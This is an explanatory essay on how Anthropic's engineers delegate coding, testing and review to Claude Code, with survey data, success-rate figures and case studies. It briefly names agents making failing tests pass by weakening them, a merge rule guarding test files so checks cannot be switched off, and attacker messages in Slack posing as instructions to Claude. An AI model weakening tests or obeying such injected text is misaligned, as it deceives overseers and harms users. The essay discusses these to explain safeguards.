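Before asking for a change, an engineer has to know what the code does now. Engineers usually found out by asking whoever wrote it. People on the Claude Code team now ask Claude first, according to *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026) by Fiona Fung, who directs engineering for Claude Code and Cowork. Claude has contributed to all the team's pull requests, so knowing whose name is on a change is no longer enough.

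The engineer then states the goal. In Anthropic's 2025 guide, *How Anthropic teams use Claude Code*, the Claude Code team advised writing detailed requests, especially where parts of a program have similar names, because Claude might otherwise change the wrong one. By June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that people supplied the goal but "no longer need to supply the method". The shop's engineer doesn't have to name the file or suggest removing the space, but does have to be clear about the result they want. "Accept these addresses" could mean storing each address with its space, and a customer might then sign up but fail to log in the next day.

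Tao, a developer who attended an Anthropic workshop on how its staff use Claude Code, noted that one way to catch misunderstandings early is to have the agent interview the person before it commits to anything. Because models are slow, a misunderstanding missed at the start may not show up until after a long wait.

Engineers put background that applies to every task in a text file, CLAUDE.md, which Claude reads at the start of a session. The shop's file might explain how to run the tests and where to put new ones. Cherny's team also records Claude's mistakes in its file so that Claude doesn't repeat them, according to AI Bubblebrain Daily News' *How Boris Cherny Uses Claude Code* (2026), a summary of a thread he posted in January. In 2025, Anthropic's data infrastructure team ended each task by asking Claude to summarize the session and suggest improvements to CLAUDE.md.

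Written rules don't always work. In *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, Osmani (2026) describes an agent that keeps failing a check for users' personal data in a program's logs. The engineer can add a more explicit rule to CLAUDE.md or create a hook, a script that runs automatically at a fixed point. Osmani says this "(mostly)" stops the problem.

A rule can also be too broad. Wu and Shihipar discussed an instruction to verify every change to what the user sees, which is sensible for a new page but excessive for a corrected typo. Limiting the rule to large changes leaves Claude to guess what counts as large. Wu tests an instruction by imagining how a well-intentioned person could misread it. In 2025 the data infrastructure team advised that the more detail people put in CLAUDE.md, the better Claude performed. But Anthropic has since cut the instructions built into Claude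 Code by 80% for its most advanced models, after finding that some examples that had helped older models were restricting newer ones.

The next step is to agree on a plan. Cherny starts in plan mode, in which Claude reads the code and proposes what to do but doesn't edit anything. Code with Andrea (2026), a programming site, reports that he revises the plan with Claude until it is good and then lets Claude make the edits without asking for approval. At the shop, Claude might propose removing spaces from input in a piece of code that also handles passwords. An engineer who knows that some customers' passwords end in a space can object before Claude writes any code. This only helps if the engineer reads the plan, and Tao's notes recommend interactive web pages over plain text for that reason.

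The Claude Code team plans bigger features less on paper than it used to. Soon after Fung joined, the team wrote what she considered a pretty good six-month roadmap, and it was out of date by the third month. Now the team builds a prototype, gets many colleagues to use it and acts on their feedback. That makes sense when prototypes are quick and easy to build, although people may discover that a design is unsound only after they have started to rely on it.

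### Letting Claude edit, run and test the code

In the 2025 guide, the Claude Code team supervised Claude differently depending on what it was changing. For prototypes and features at the edges of the product, engineers switched on "auto-accept mode" and let Claude write code, run tests and try again in a loop. For the core of the product, they gave detailed instructions and watched Claude work, checking the code's style and structure. They also committed the code regularly so they could go back if Claude went off track.

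How long an engineer can leave Claude to work alone depends largely on whether Claude can find its own mistakes. The engineer supplies a check that Claude can run to see whether it has succeeded. Wolff already stressed the importance of these feedback loops in his 2025 talk. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) lists tests, a build of the program, or a screenshot to compare with the design as possible checks. Claude has to run the check and show the output. A second agent then reads the change in a fresh session, without the conversation that led to it, and a colleague might look at it only after that.

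Tests can mislead Claude as well as help it. Claude could write code that removes spaces correctly and passes a small test, but customers would still be stuck if the sign-up page rejected the address before that code ran. Osmani therefore recommends end-to-end tests above all. At the shop, such a test would fill in the form with a space after the address, submit it and wait for the confirmation page.

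Osmani also recommends property tests, in which the engineer writes down something that must always be true and a program generates thousands of inputs to try to disprove it. The shop's rule might be that adding spaces to the end of a valid address never changes which account it belongs to. The program picks the inputs instead of Claude, so they are less likely to miss the same cases as Claude's code.

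Poor tests also make the agent work less carefully. If a test sometimes fails for no reason, the agent tends to run it again instead of fixing the code. If the tests are slow, it runs them less often, and it becomes harder to tell which change caused a failure. Lesse's platform team lets agents repair tests on their own, according to 杨. This saves people some tedious work, but an agent can make a failing test pass by weakening it.

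Osmani reports that a separate grader, which checked Claude's work against a list of criteria, raised its success rate by up to 10 points in one set of internal tests. Those tests covered generating structured files, so the benefit for ordinary programming could be smaller.

### What "I edit it" means

In 2025, engineers often corrected Claude's work by editing the code themselves. Those on the Claude Code team would give Claude an abstract problem, review a solution that was about 80% complete, and take over "for final refinements". They built Vim mode, which adds keyboard shortcuts from an old text editor, in a similar way. Claude's unsupervised work made up roughly 70% of the finished version, and the rest took a few more rounds.

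The alternative is to tell Claude what is wrong. The shop's engineer could write that the change also affects passwords and should leave them alone. Claude would then find the lines, change them and run the tests again. This is editing in the sense that an editor might return an article with comments instead of rewriting it. Cherny must work like this, since he doesn't make even small changes by hand. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company's engineers as "directing and reviewing, rather than typing it themselves".

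So the engineers Amodei quoted in January 2026 could have meant either kind of editing. Fung said in June that she didn't think she had seen a commit made without Claude's help in four months, but that doesn't show which kind they meant, because an engineer could have retyped half of a commit that Claude helped with.

Both kinds of correction have become less common. Anthropic says that over a year, its staff steadily became less likely to correct Claude, redirect it or take over from it during a task. On the most open-ended tasks, 76% of sessions in May 2026 succeeded without corrections, up from about 26% six months earlier, though another copy of Claude judged the sessions, so the percentages may be off. Amodei spoke only about two months into that rise, when anyone giving Claude very open-ended work probably still had plenty to edit.

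### Submitting the change

After opening a pull request, an engineer used to face a series of small interruptions, such as tests failing on the server, reviewers' comments, and conflicts with a colleague's changes to the same lines. In 2025, Claude could already handle simple comments at Anthropic, such as a request to rename something. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes how an agent can now do most of this follow-up.

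When the engineer types "/ship", Claude commits the changes, uploads them and opens a pull request in the engineer's name. It then reviews the code and fixes the problems it considers real. For up to seven days, it watches the pull request and works on failed tests, conflicts and reviewers' comments. That leaves the engineer to define what to build and what standard a change must meet before it merges. Automated and human reviewers apply that standard.

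The command commits everything the engineer has changed, which Osmani warns can surprise people. If the shop's engineer had a half-finished discount feature in the same folder, it could end up in the pull request with the email fix. But Claude won't use the command to commit files that look as if they contain secrets, or files that set its own rules, such as CLAUDE.md, so a person has to commit those.

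### Several sessions at once

While Claude works, an engineer can start another task. "I run 5 Claudes in parallel in my terminal," Cherny wrote in January 2026, in a post that VentureBeat quoted. The terminal is the text window where programmers enter commands. He numbered its tabs from 1 to 5 and had his computer notify him when a session needed his input. He also ran five to ten sessions on the web, moved work between the web and his terminal, and started tasks from his phone every morning. Each local session had its own copy of the codebase, so they couldn't overwrite each other's edits.

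Other teams at Anthropic were already running sessions in parallel in 2025. The data infrastructure team kept several open for different projects and returned to them hours or days later. Sessions on separate projects are easier to keep track of than five sessions changing the same program, because the projects are less related.

Cherny's setup had changed again by June 2026, according to a secondhand account from Vibe Code HQ (2026). He had replaced six terminal tabs with one that showed all his agents, and he let the desktop app make the separate copies of the code. He was doing about half of his engineering on his phone. A colleague was puzzled that Cherny kept merging changes when nobody had unlocked the laptop at his desk for days, then realized he was working from his couch.

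The number of sessions one person can manage depends on how often each needs attention. If an engineer has twelve sessions and each needs a decision every half hour, they have two and a half minutes for each decision, which is hardly enough time to read any code. If each session can run for three hours on its own, they have fifteen minutes.

Osmani similarly says that people who have to check everything themselves can run only one or two sessions, but with reliable automatic checks they can run "dozens or hundreds". Across Anthropic, Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026 agents were working six hours in interactive sessions for every hour employees worked, and that human attention had become the bottleneck.

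Agents working side by side can also act before the people responsible for them know about it. O'Reilly, a technical publisher, recounts that a teammate's Claude spotted and fixed an issue before Wu had dealt with it. She found out only when her own Claude noticed that the change was already in the code. The result was welcome, but the two agents could just as easily have spent an afternoon on the same problem or fixed it in incompatible ways.

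### From the terminal to the team chat

All of those sessions belonged to individual engineers. Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched on 23 June 2026, brings Claude into a team's conversations on Slack, a workplace chat service. Fortune (2026) compared it to a virtual employee. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), anyone in a channel can tag Claude with a request, and Claude breaks the task into stages, works through them and posts the result in the conversation. Everyone in the channel shares the same Claude, so one colleague can see what it is doing and continue where another left off. Claude remembers relevant information from the channel and can schedule work for itself over hours or days.

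Some work can therefore start without an engineer. Wu described giving Tag a standing instruction to monitor bug reports, prepare fixes and notify the engineer who last worked on the code. If the shop used Tag, a support agent could post the email complaint in the channel, and the engineer might first hear about the problem when the fix was ready to review. For a feature in Cowork, Wu said, a product manager asks Tag for a first version, and Tag posts a recording of it working. Designers then join the conversation and ask for revisions before an engineer finishes the feature and puts it into production.

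Anthropic said at the launch that its internal version of Tag created 65% of its product team's code. About a week later, Wu gave the same percentage for a slightly different measure, the share of her product engineering team's pull requests that Tag landed. *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026) also counts pull requests and specifies that they are the Claude Code team's. Neither measure covers all of Anthropic.

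Counting pull requests could give a very different figure from counting lines of code. If a team merges 65 pull requests of 10 lines from Tag and 35 of 200 lines from elsewhere, Tag accounts for 65% of the pull requests but only 8.5% of the lines. Tag's changes may be smaller than average, since Wu recommends it for follow-up work, such as bug reports that come in after a feature's release, and prefers Claude Code for complex tasks that need close attention. The 65% is probably best read as a share of pull requests, since Wu specified what she was counting. It also isn't comparable to the 80% of merged lines that Anthropic attributed to Claude in May, which covered the whole company and every way of using Claude.

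Shihipar thinks people write more careful instructions when they work in public, where colleagues can see both the request and the result. But working in public also lets more people influence the agent. A customer feedback channel could contain an attacker's message written to look like an instruction to Claude. Tag uses Auto Mode to check its actions and can have its own login details, so that it doesn't act under an employee's name. Administrators can limit what it can access in each channel and see a log of what it did and who asked.

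### A crash traced to one setting

*When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, the programs Anthropic runs to train its models. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computers involved, but little else, and nobody told it where to look.

Claude worked through the running jobs and tested one environment setting at a time. These settings affect how a program runs without changing its code. If a job crashes only when a setting is on, that setting is very likely involved. Claude traced the problem to an obscure debugging flag, a switch that programmers normally use to help find faults. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally have taken two to three days.

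The agent loop suits this kind of search because Claude can use each result to decide what to try next, and it doesn't get bored. The method also guards against Claude's tendency to mistake a coincidence for a cause, which Palcuie described in his talk on using Claude when Anthropic's services break. Reading the logs might have turned up several things that changed around the time of the upgrade, and turning each one on and off shows which matters.

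Anthropic picked this example to illustrate its hardest category of task, the one with the 76% success rate, so it shows what Claude can do when things go well. Very little of the work involved writing code. The fix may have changed only one setting, which would add almost nothing to a count of merged lines even though it saved the engineer days of work.

### Eight hundred fixes in a month

Claude's work on API errors in April 2026 was much more repetitive. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another. Claude shipped over 800 fixes that month, which reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand.

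The engineer who oversaw the work estimated that a person would have needed four years. That is a little over one working day per fix, which is believable if each fix requires understanding a different piece of unfamiliar code. But Anthropic cites the project as an example of work that wouldn't have happened without Claude, so the company gained a more reliable API but didn't save four years of an engineer's time.

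The engineer can't have read every fix very closely. April 2026 had 22 working days, so 800 fixes come to about 36 a day, or one every 13 minutes if the engineer spent eight hours a day on nothing else. Presumably the engineer chose the target, looked at some of the changes, and relied on tests and automated review for the rest. Anthropic doesn't explain how the engineer and Claude divided the work.

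A project like this is relatively easy to delegate because the goal is a number everyone can watch. If a batch of fixes doesn't reduce the errors, the engineer soon knows. But the number isn't a perfect check, because code can stop reporting an error while the cause remains.

### Moving an API from Python to Rust

Anthropic's Messages API is the main route by which customers, and Anthropic's own apps, reach Claude. Its traffic grew roughly 1,800-fold between early 2024 and the fall of 2026. Anthropic wanted to move the code from Python, which is convenient for programmers, to Rust, which uses far less processing power. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a first version of the core request path, the code that handles each incoming request, in about a week. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026) reports that the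 code then needed months of testing and human review before it was ready for customers.

The hard part was knowing whether the new version behaved like the old one. Anthropic had tests, but users of a live system often depend on quirks that no test covers. For example, the Python version of an API might ignore a misspelled option in a customer's request, while the Rust version rejects the whole request. Rejecting it might be the better design, but the customer's program would stop working.

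Anthropic therefore checked the new API against the old one, using what Osmani calls a differential test. Engineers send the same inputs to both systems and compare the outputs. The inputs should be random or come from real traffic, so that they include cases nobody thought of. The engineers filter out differences that don't matter, such as extra spaces, and keep a list of those they have decided to allow. Any other difference is a fault. At Anthropic, teams of Claude agents found and fixed the differences between the two versions.

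In October, Lesse described how the work was divided when a large codebase was moved from Python to Rust. She was almost certainly referring to this project. 杨 reports that her engineers designed the checks to confirm the result was what they wanted. Agents then developed the components, monitored them and did much of the detailed checking. By her account, the people wrote no code, but they had to work out what would count as proof that the new system was safe to use.

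Anthropic announced on 25 November 2026 that the move was complete and that each request now used about 70% less processor time. If Claude had written the first version instantly, the project would have finished only about a week sooner. Further time savings would have to come mostly from the months of checking, when agents were already doing much of the work.

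## Which work do engineers keep for themselves?

In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers kept design, strategy and questions of taste for themselves, along with work that would be hard to check. Over the next year, Claude took on longer and vaguer tasks, and people's share of the work narrowed toward choosing which problems to work on and which results to trust. The evidence for 2025 comes largely from the engineers' own accounts, while the evidence for 2026 comes mostly from Claude models that Anthropic used to grade other Claude models' work.

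### How Anthropic studied its staff

Anthropic surveyed 132 people in August 2025. It posted the survey in several Slack channels, which brought in 68 replies, and wrote directly to 207 people on 20 varied teams, of whom 64 answered. The researchers also interviewed 53 of the respondents and analyzed 200,000 Claude Code transcripts from February and August of that year. A transcript records what the person typed and what Claude did.

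Writing to people directly made the sample less dependent on enthusiasts, but more than two-thirds of them didn't answer. The replies weren't anonymous, and some questions asked people to recall how they had worked a year earlier. On average, respondents said Claude was involved in 59% of their work, up from the 28% they recalled for the year before.

These problems matter less for the findings on delegation. Staff were describing their current habits, and anyone trying to please Anthropic would probably have exaggerated how much they could leave to Claude. Their answers were low, which makes them easier to believe.

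### What staff handed over

Many of the interviewees' rules depended on how hard the result was to check. One said Claude was amazing for "everything where validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". The online shop's email fix is easy to check, because the engineer can type in an address with a space after it and see at once whether the page accepts it. A new database design is harder to judge, because the engineer might not learn for a year that it becomes slow when the shop has ten times as many customers.

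Staff also gave Claude fairly self-contained parts of a project, and code whose quality didn't matter much. Many used it for subjects they didn't know well, as long as the task was simple. That condition is sensible, because people working outside their field may not recognize a bad answer. Some interviewees preferred to use Claude on familiar subjects for this reason. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a very talented junior engineer might suggest.

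Engineers also gave Claude boring work, but boredom can't have been their main reason for using it. One person said they were less likely to use Claude the more excited they were about a task. On average, though, respondents said they wouldn't have enjoyed doing 44% of their Claude-assisted work themselves, which implies they would have enjoyed more than half of it.

Engineers kept some easy work for themselves because explaining it to Claude took too long. One said they probably wouldn't use Claude for a task of less than ten minutes. Another said the biggest obstacle was the "cold start problem", meaning that they knew a lot about their team's code that Claude didn't, and it was often quicker to make a change than to explain all of it. A CLAUDE.md file helps because the engineer has to write the background only once.

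### What they kept

The interviewees consistently kept strategic thinking for themselves, as well as design decisions that required "taste" or knowledge of the organization. Taste here means judging what is good when no test can settle it. For example, Claude could build the shop's sign-up page with or without a box for a phone number. The right choice depends on how badly the sales team wants the numbers and how many customers would give up when asked for one, and Claude may have no way to find out either of these.

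The survey results are consistent with this. Of the respondents, 55% used Claude daily for debugging and 37% for new features, while high-level design and planning was among the less common uses. This may be partly because engineers debug more often than they design.

Many interviewees described the boundary between the work they delegated and the work they kept as a "moving target". One compared Claude to Google Maps, which they had first used only for unfamiliar routes and now used even for their daily commute. Similarly, they had at first asked Claude for code in SQL, a database language they didn't know, but not in Python, which they did. So Claude could probably have done some of the work that people kept, but they didn't trust it to yet. A few also kept tasks to stay in practice.

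### How Claude could be involved in most work and do little of it alone

More than half of the respondents to Anthropic's survey said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work to Claude, even though it was involved in 59% of their work on average. The survey asked about involvement and delegation separately. An engineer who asked Claude to explain an error message and then fixed the code by hand could count the whole task as work that "currently involves Claude", even if it was not work they "could currently fully delegate".

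Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week and matches both figures. Claude is involved in about 24 of those hours, but the engineer could fully hand over at most 8 hours of work. That leaves at least 16 hours in which the engineer works with Claude, giving instructions, checking results and asking for changes.

The questionnaire didn't define "fully delegate". Anthropic acknowledges that some people may have taken it to mean work that needs no checking, and others work that needs only light oversight. An engineer who glances at a one-line fix before merging it could answer either way. The lowest band also includes both people who could delegate nothing and people who could delegate a full day's work each week.

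An engineer who never types code could also belong in the lowest band, because someone who checks every line Claude writes hasn't fully delegated anything. So the low figure is compatible with what Amodei's engineers told him, since they said they edited the model's code. But it suggests that, five months before Davos, few people at Anthropic could fully delegate most of their work to Claude.

The questionnaire also asked staff to predict how much they could fully delegate by August 2026. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published those predictions or asked the question again. The closest later result comes from the October 2026 survey, in which more than half of staff thought AI could do 80% or more of their work by 2030. Sacher and colleagues found that only 5% of US workers expected the same of their own jobs.

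### Longer stretches without a person

The transcripts, which don't depend on anyone's memory or politeness, show that Claude did more between human messages in August 2025 than in February, and that people gave it harder tasks.

| Average or share in the transcripts | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Most tool calls in a row without human input | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| Human turns per transcript | 6.2 | 4.1 |
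| Task complexity, from 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Transcripts that involve new features | 14.3% | 36.9% |
| Transcripts that involve code design or planning | 1.0% | 9.9% |

A human turn is one message from the person. Harder tasks would normally require more messages, yet the number fell by a third while complexity rose. Some of the change could come from people learning to use Claude Code, which was new in February.

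The last two rows are shares of use, not amounts of work. If staff ran 1,000 sessions in each month, the number that involved planning rose from 10 to 99. If they ran 10,000 in August instead, the number rose to 990. Anthropic's sampling method can't distinguish between these cases.

Someone can ask Claude to draft a plan and still make the important choices, so the rise in planning does not necessarily contradict the interviewees' claim that they kept design for themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. The users were mostly customers, so the results may not match those for Anthropic's own engineers. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of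 the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

A count like this doesn't measure how much each decision mattered. If the shop's engineer decides to replace the whole payment system and Claude decides which part to replace first, each choice counts as one planning decision. So the 70% of planning decisions that people made could include nearly all of the important ones, or less than 70% of them.

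Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's most challenging tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The August figure is higher than the 4.1 human turns in the table for the same month, so the two studies must have counted different things or different sessions, and their figures shouldn't be combined into a single trend.

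Anthropic also examined why work stopped, this time across Claude Code users in general. People most often interrupted Claude to provide missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). In another 7%, they wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing the result or committing it. When Claude stopped on its own, it most often did so to offer a choice between approaches (35% of those stops).

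New users let Claude act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that new users are more likely to approve each action before Claude takes it, while experienced users are more likely to let Claude work and step in if something goes wrong.

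### What the 76% success rate can miss

In May 2026, Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic counts a task as open-ended if nobody has clearly specified the problem and the engineer doesn't know what a solution would look like. A Claude model judged the sessions, counting one as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections.

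The judge can't account for what happens after the session. If Claude's email fix passes its tests but locks some customers out a week later, the session still counts as a success. The session will also contain no correction if the engineer overlooks a mistake, or notices it but closes the session and fixes the code by hand. The judge is also a Claude model, so it may miss errors it would have made itself.

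Success rates depend heavily on how strictly success is defined. In the study of 400,000 sessions, Anthropic found that people in software jobs achieved at least partial success in 89% of the sessions that produced code. The rate was 34% when Anthropic counted only full successes with hard evidence, such as passing tests or a matching commit. Many of the other sessions may have gone well without leaving such evidence. For the 76% figure, Anthropic defined success more strictly than partial success but didn't mention requiring hard evidence.

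The rate also leaves out work that engineers didn't give to Claude. Suppose an engineer has ten vague problems, keeps six that Claude would probably get wrong, and hands over the other four. If Claude solves three, its success rate is 75%, although it has solved only three of the ten. The rate could also fall while Claude improves, because engineers may give it harder problems as they come to trust it.

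The increase is probably more reliable than the 76% figure. If Anthropic used the same judge throughout, any leniency would have inflated both the early and late figures. Only a large change in the tasks or the grading could produce a 50-point rise without any real improvement. So by May, engineers could probably hand over many vague problems that they would have had to guide Claude through the previous autumn.

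### A test of research judgment

Solving a vague problem requires many small decisions about what to try next. Anthropic tested whether Claude could make them well, using sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude. The problems included finding out why a training run kept crashing, which is similar to the debugging engineers do.

The testers picked 129 moments when a researcher had led the session off course for a while. They showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked each what it would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher chose the better next step.

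Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice in about 66 of the 129 moments (51%). Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026, did so in about 83 (64%). With a sample this small, chance alone could move either percentage by about eight points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Opus 4.5 won about half the time, but this doesn't show that it was as good as a researcher. The testers had deliberately chosen moments when the researcher did badly, and even a weaker researcher might have done better at those moments. The judge also knew that the researcher's step had led to a detour, but couldn't know where the model's suggestion would have led.

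Anthropic checked for this problem with 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong. In those cases, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

How a model would compare in ordinary work depends on how often researchers go wrong, which Anthropic doesn't report. Suppose a researcher goes wrong at one decision in ten. A model that has the better idea at 64% of the wrong decisions and 20% of the good ones would have the better idea at about 24% of all decisions. It would win half the time only if the researcher went wrong at about two-thirds of decisions. This is a rough guide, because many real decisions are neither strong nor clearly mistaken, and the 20% is for the models in general, not Mythos Preview alone.

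The model could still be very useful to a researcher who is stuck, but people on a detour usually don't know it yet. If they followed the model's suggestion whenever it differed from their own plan, they would escape some detours but abandon many good ideas. Someone still has to judge which suggestions to take, and the test doesn't show that Claude can do this.

### Choosing the problem

*When AI builds itself* compares Claude's progress to an employee's career. A new employee might be told to fix a broken export button. A more experienced one might be asked to find out why a network slows down under heavy load, and choose the method themselves. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. In June 2026, Anthropic said that Claude could work out how to solve an underspecified problem, but that its judgment about which goals to choose still had large gaps.

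In a research project that Anthropic published in April 2026, people chose the goal and Claude agents designed all of their own experiments. The goal was to find out whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic took the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers, and measured how much of it the strong model closed under the weak model's supervision. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while the Claude agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours.

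People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models. The project also suited Claude in the way staff had described in 2025, because the agents could easily tell from the score whether an idea had worked. A team deciding what to build next quarter has no such score and may not know for months whether it chose well.

Wilmers and colleagues found that by October 2026, Anthropic's hiring managers were putting more emphasis on autonomy and judgment relative to technical expertise and implementation. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026), a software engineer outside the company, infers that agents can take over well-defined tasks but can't yet replace a senior engineer's judgment, and that Anthropic doesn't trust them to work as independently as one. His inference is reasonable, but it relies on what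 managers look for in new staff, which is only indirect evidence of what the agents can do.

Engineers have also taken on new work. Anthropic calls managing agents "meta-work", which includes writing instructions for them and monitoring what they do. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* that meta-work grew from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions. Hochstein notes that the share was highest among infrastructure staff, at 29%. He quotes an engineer who compared the agents to children who ask for help with the same urgency whether they want a juice box opened or are bleeding from a cut finger, so the engineer has to work out which one to help first.

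## Who checks the code, and how good is it?

On the Claude Code team, automated tests and Claude do most of the checking. Both check every change, and the lowest-risk changes can then merge without a person's approval. The best evidence on quality is a comparison in which agents' code lasted about as well as code the same people had written by hand. The comparison can't show that the two are equally good, because people chose which code to give to agents and some faults take a long time to appear.

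### From a finished change to a release

Wang describes the order of checks on a change to Claude Code. The team keeps its code separate from the codebase that most of Anthropic shares, so other teams may work differently.

Suppose the online shop handled its email fix the same way. Before the engineer opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reads the change in a fresh session. Once the pull request is open, a server runs the required tests again, and a failure blocks the merge. Several Claude agents also look for bugs in parallel. One might report that the fix removes spaces from passwords too. Other agents check each report and vote on whether it is right, and only the bugs they confirm appear on the pull request. A separate security review looks for anything an attacker could exploit. Nobody can merge the change while either review has an unresolved finding.

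A program called a classifier then decides whether the change needs approval from nobody, one person or two. An agent's approval never counts as a person's. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a programmer's critique of the process, lists files that always need a person's approval: those for billing, for the program that updates Claude Code on customers' computers, and for controlling the automated tests. The test files are included because a bad change to them could switch off the other checks.

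A merge queue tests the change again, together with anything colleagues have merged in the meantime. Anthropic's staff use the new version first, and customers then get it gradually. The change's author and the engineer on call watch for problems, and can switch a new feature off quickly or remove the change from the codebase. The team expects every check to miss something, so it has worked hard to make mistakes easy to undo.

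Letting changes through without human approval seems to be fairly new. Anthropic began selling its automated reviewer in March 2026, and its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) said the tool would not approve pull requests because "that's still a human call". By October, the Claude Code team's classifier could waive human approval. The findings of the reviewer sold to customers neither approve nor block a change, according to Anthropic's product documentation, *Code Review*.

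Elsewhere at Anthropic, the rules depend on the risk. Clinton, the company's deputy head of information security, writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that some entire codebases have strict human approval, and that the company reserves human review for "regulated or truly critical code". People also check a sample of the automated approvals afterward, weighted toward the riskier ones. When the security team introduces a new AI reviewer, a person has to approve its comments until it has earned some trust, and the team tests it by trying to slip malicious changes past it.

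Fung wants people involved where they know something Claude may not. She lists lawyers for legal risk, specialists for security-sensitive code, and designers and product managers for taste.

A change that needs no approval may still have had some human attention. The Claude Code team's goal is for most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. But traditional review brings in someone who doesn't share the author's assumptions. If the shop's engineer wrongly believes that no password ends in a space, a colleague might know better. Without a reviewer, the engineer has to rely on Claude to notice the mistake.

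### Why people couldn't keep up

In May 2026, about 2,500 changes a day landed in Anthropic's main codebase, according to Wang. By September, the number was over 30,000. Reviewing each change for ten minutes would have taken about 52 people working full eight-hour days in May, and more than 625 in September.

Reviewers were already struggling before that. In March, Anthropic said that code output per engineer had tripled in a year and that many pull requests got a quick skim instead of a close reading. Only 16% of pull requests had been getting substantive comments, compared with 54% with the automated reviewer. Reviewers didn't necessarily neglect the other 84%, since those pull requests may have been fine. But unless the code suddenly got much worse, people had probably been missing a lot.

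Nobody could read everything the agents produce. Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long employees would need to read a week's output from their own agents, and Hochstein gives the results by department. The last column below shows the amount of text, calculated from those hours, in tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write).

| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week | Tokens implied |
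|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% | 240,000 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% | 520,000 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% | 860,000 |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% | 8,480,000 |

The researchers assumed that a token is 0.75 words and that people read 250 words a minute. At that speed, someone would need 424 hours, more than the 168 in a week, to read 6.36 million words, or about 8.5 million tokens.

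Only part of the 424 hours would go to reviewing code, because an agent's output also includes plans, explanations, commands and drafts that it later replaces. Cherny's figures from December 2025 suggest that finished code may be a small share. He added 40,000 lines in thirty days, or about 9,300 a week. At roughly ten tokens per line, that is 93,000 tokens, around 1% of 8.5 million. For an engineer who merged five times as much, the share would be about 5%.

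But people can't check code at 250 words a minute. If a careful colleague reviews 500 lines an hour, one week of Cherny's code would take almost 19 hours, nearly half a working week. So human review would be a bottleneck even if people read only the finished code.

Agents also wait for people during the work. According to the Korean summary *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, agents in interactive sessions spend about 80% of the time waiting for human input. Quiroz-Gutierrez instead reports that this waiting makes up 80% of delays, which could be much less time. Hochstein's account supports the Korean version, since he writes that agents spend more time waiting for people than working. Some of this waiting is for answers or new instructions, so a shortage of reviewers doesn't explain all of it.

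### What the automated reviewer catches

In Anthropic's March figures, its review tool reported at least one finding on 84% of pull requests that changed more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 findings per pull request. For pull requests that changed fewer than 50 lines, the share was 31% and the average was 0.5. The tool assigns more agents to large changes, and an average review takes about 20 minutes.

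Small changes produce more findings per line than large ones. Half a finding in fewer than 50 lines is more than one per 100 lines, while 7.5 findings in over 1,000 lines is less than 0.75 per 100. Large changes may contain more routine code, or the reviewer may overlook more in them.

Small changes can also do serious damage. Anthropic describes a routine-looking one-line change to a live service. The reviewer marked it as critical because it would have stopped the service from verifying users' identities. The engineer fixed it before the merge and later said they wouldn't have caught the problem themselves.

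Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect, which is encouraging because people soon ignore a reviewer that keeps raising false alarms. But an engineer who disagrees with a finding may just move on without marking it, and the figure doesn't cover bugs that the reviewer missed. Clinton says the security team gained confidence in the findings by requiring agents to write a proof of each one.

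Anthropic has published one result on missed bugs. The company examined the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat website, and found that an automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of them before release. Anthropic cites this in its June article as evidence that Claude now catches mistakes that excellent engineers missed.

Catching a third of these bugs is a good result, because all of them had already got past the checks in place at the time. The reviewer would still have missed about two thirds, and those would have reached customers unless something else caught them.

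The result may not apply to new bugs, though. Clinton writes that the review agents can look up past incidents, so a fair test would have to hide those records from them. Anthropic doesn't say whether it hid them. According to paddo, the Claude Code team also turns past incidents into test cases and keeps a change to its reviewer only if the score improves. This is a sensible way to avoid repeating mistakes, but the reviewer will probably do better on incidents the team has used for tuning than on new ones.

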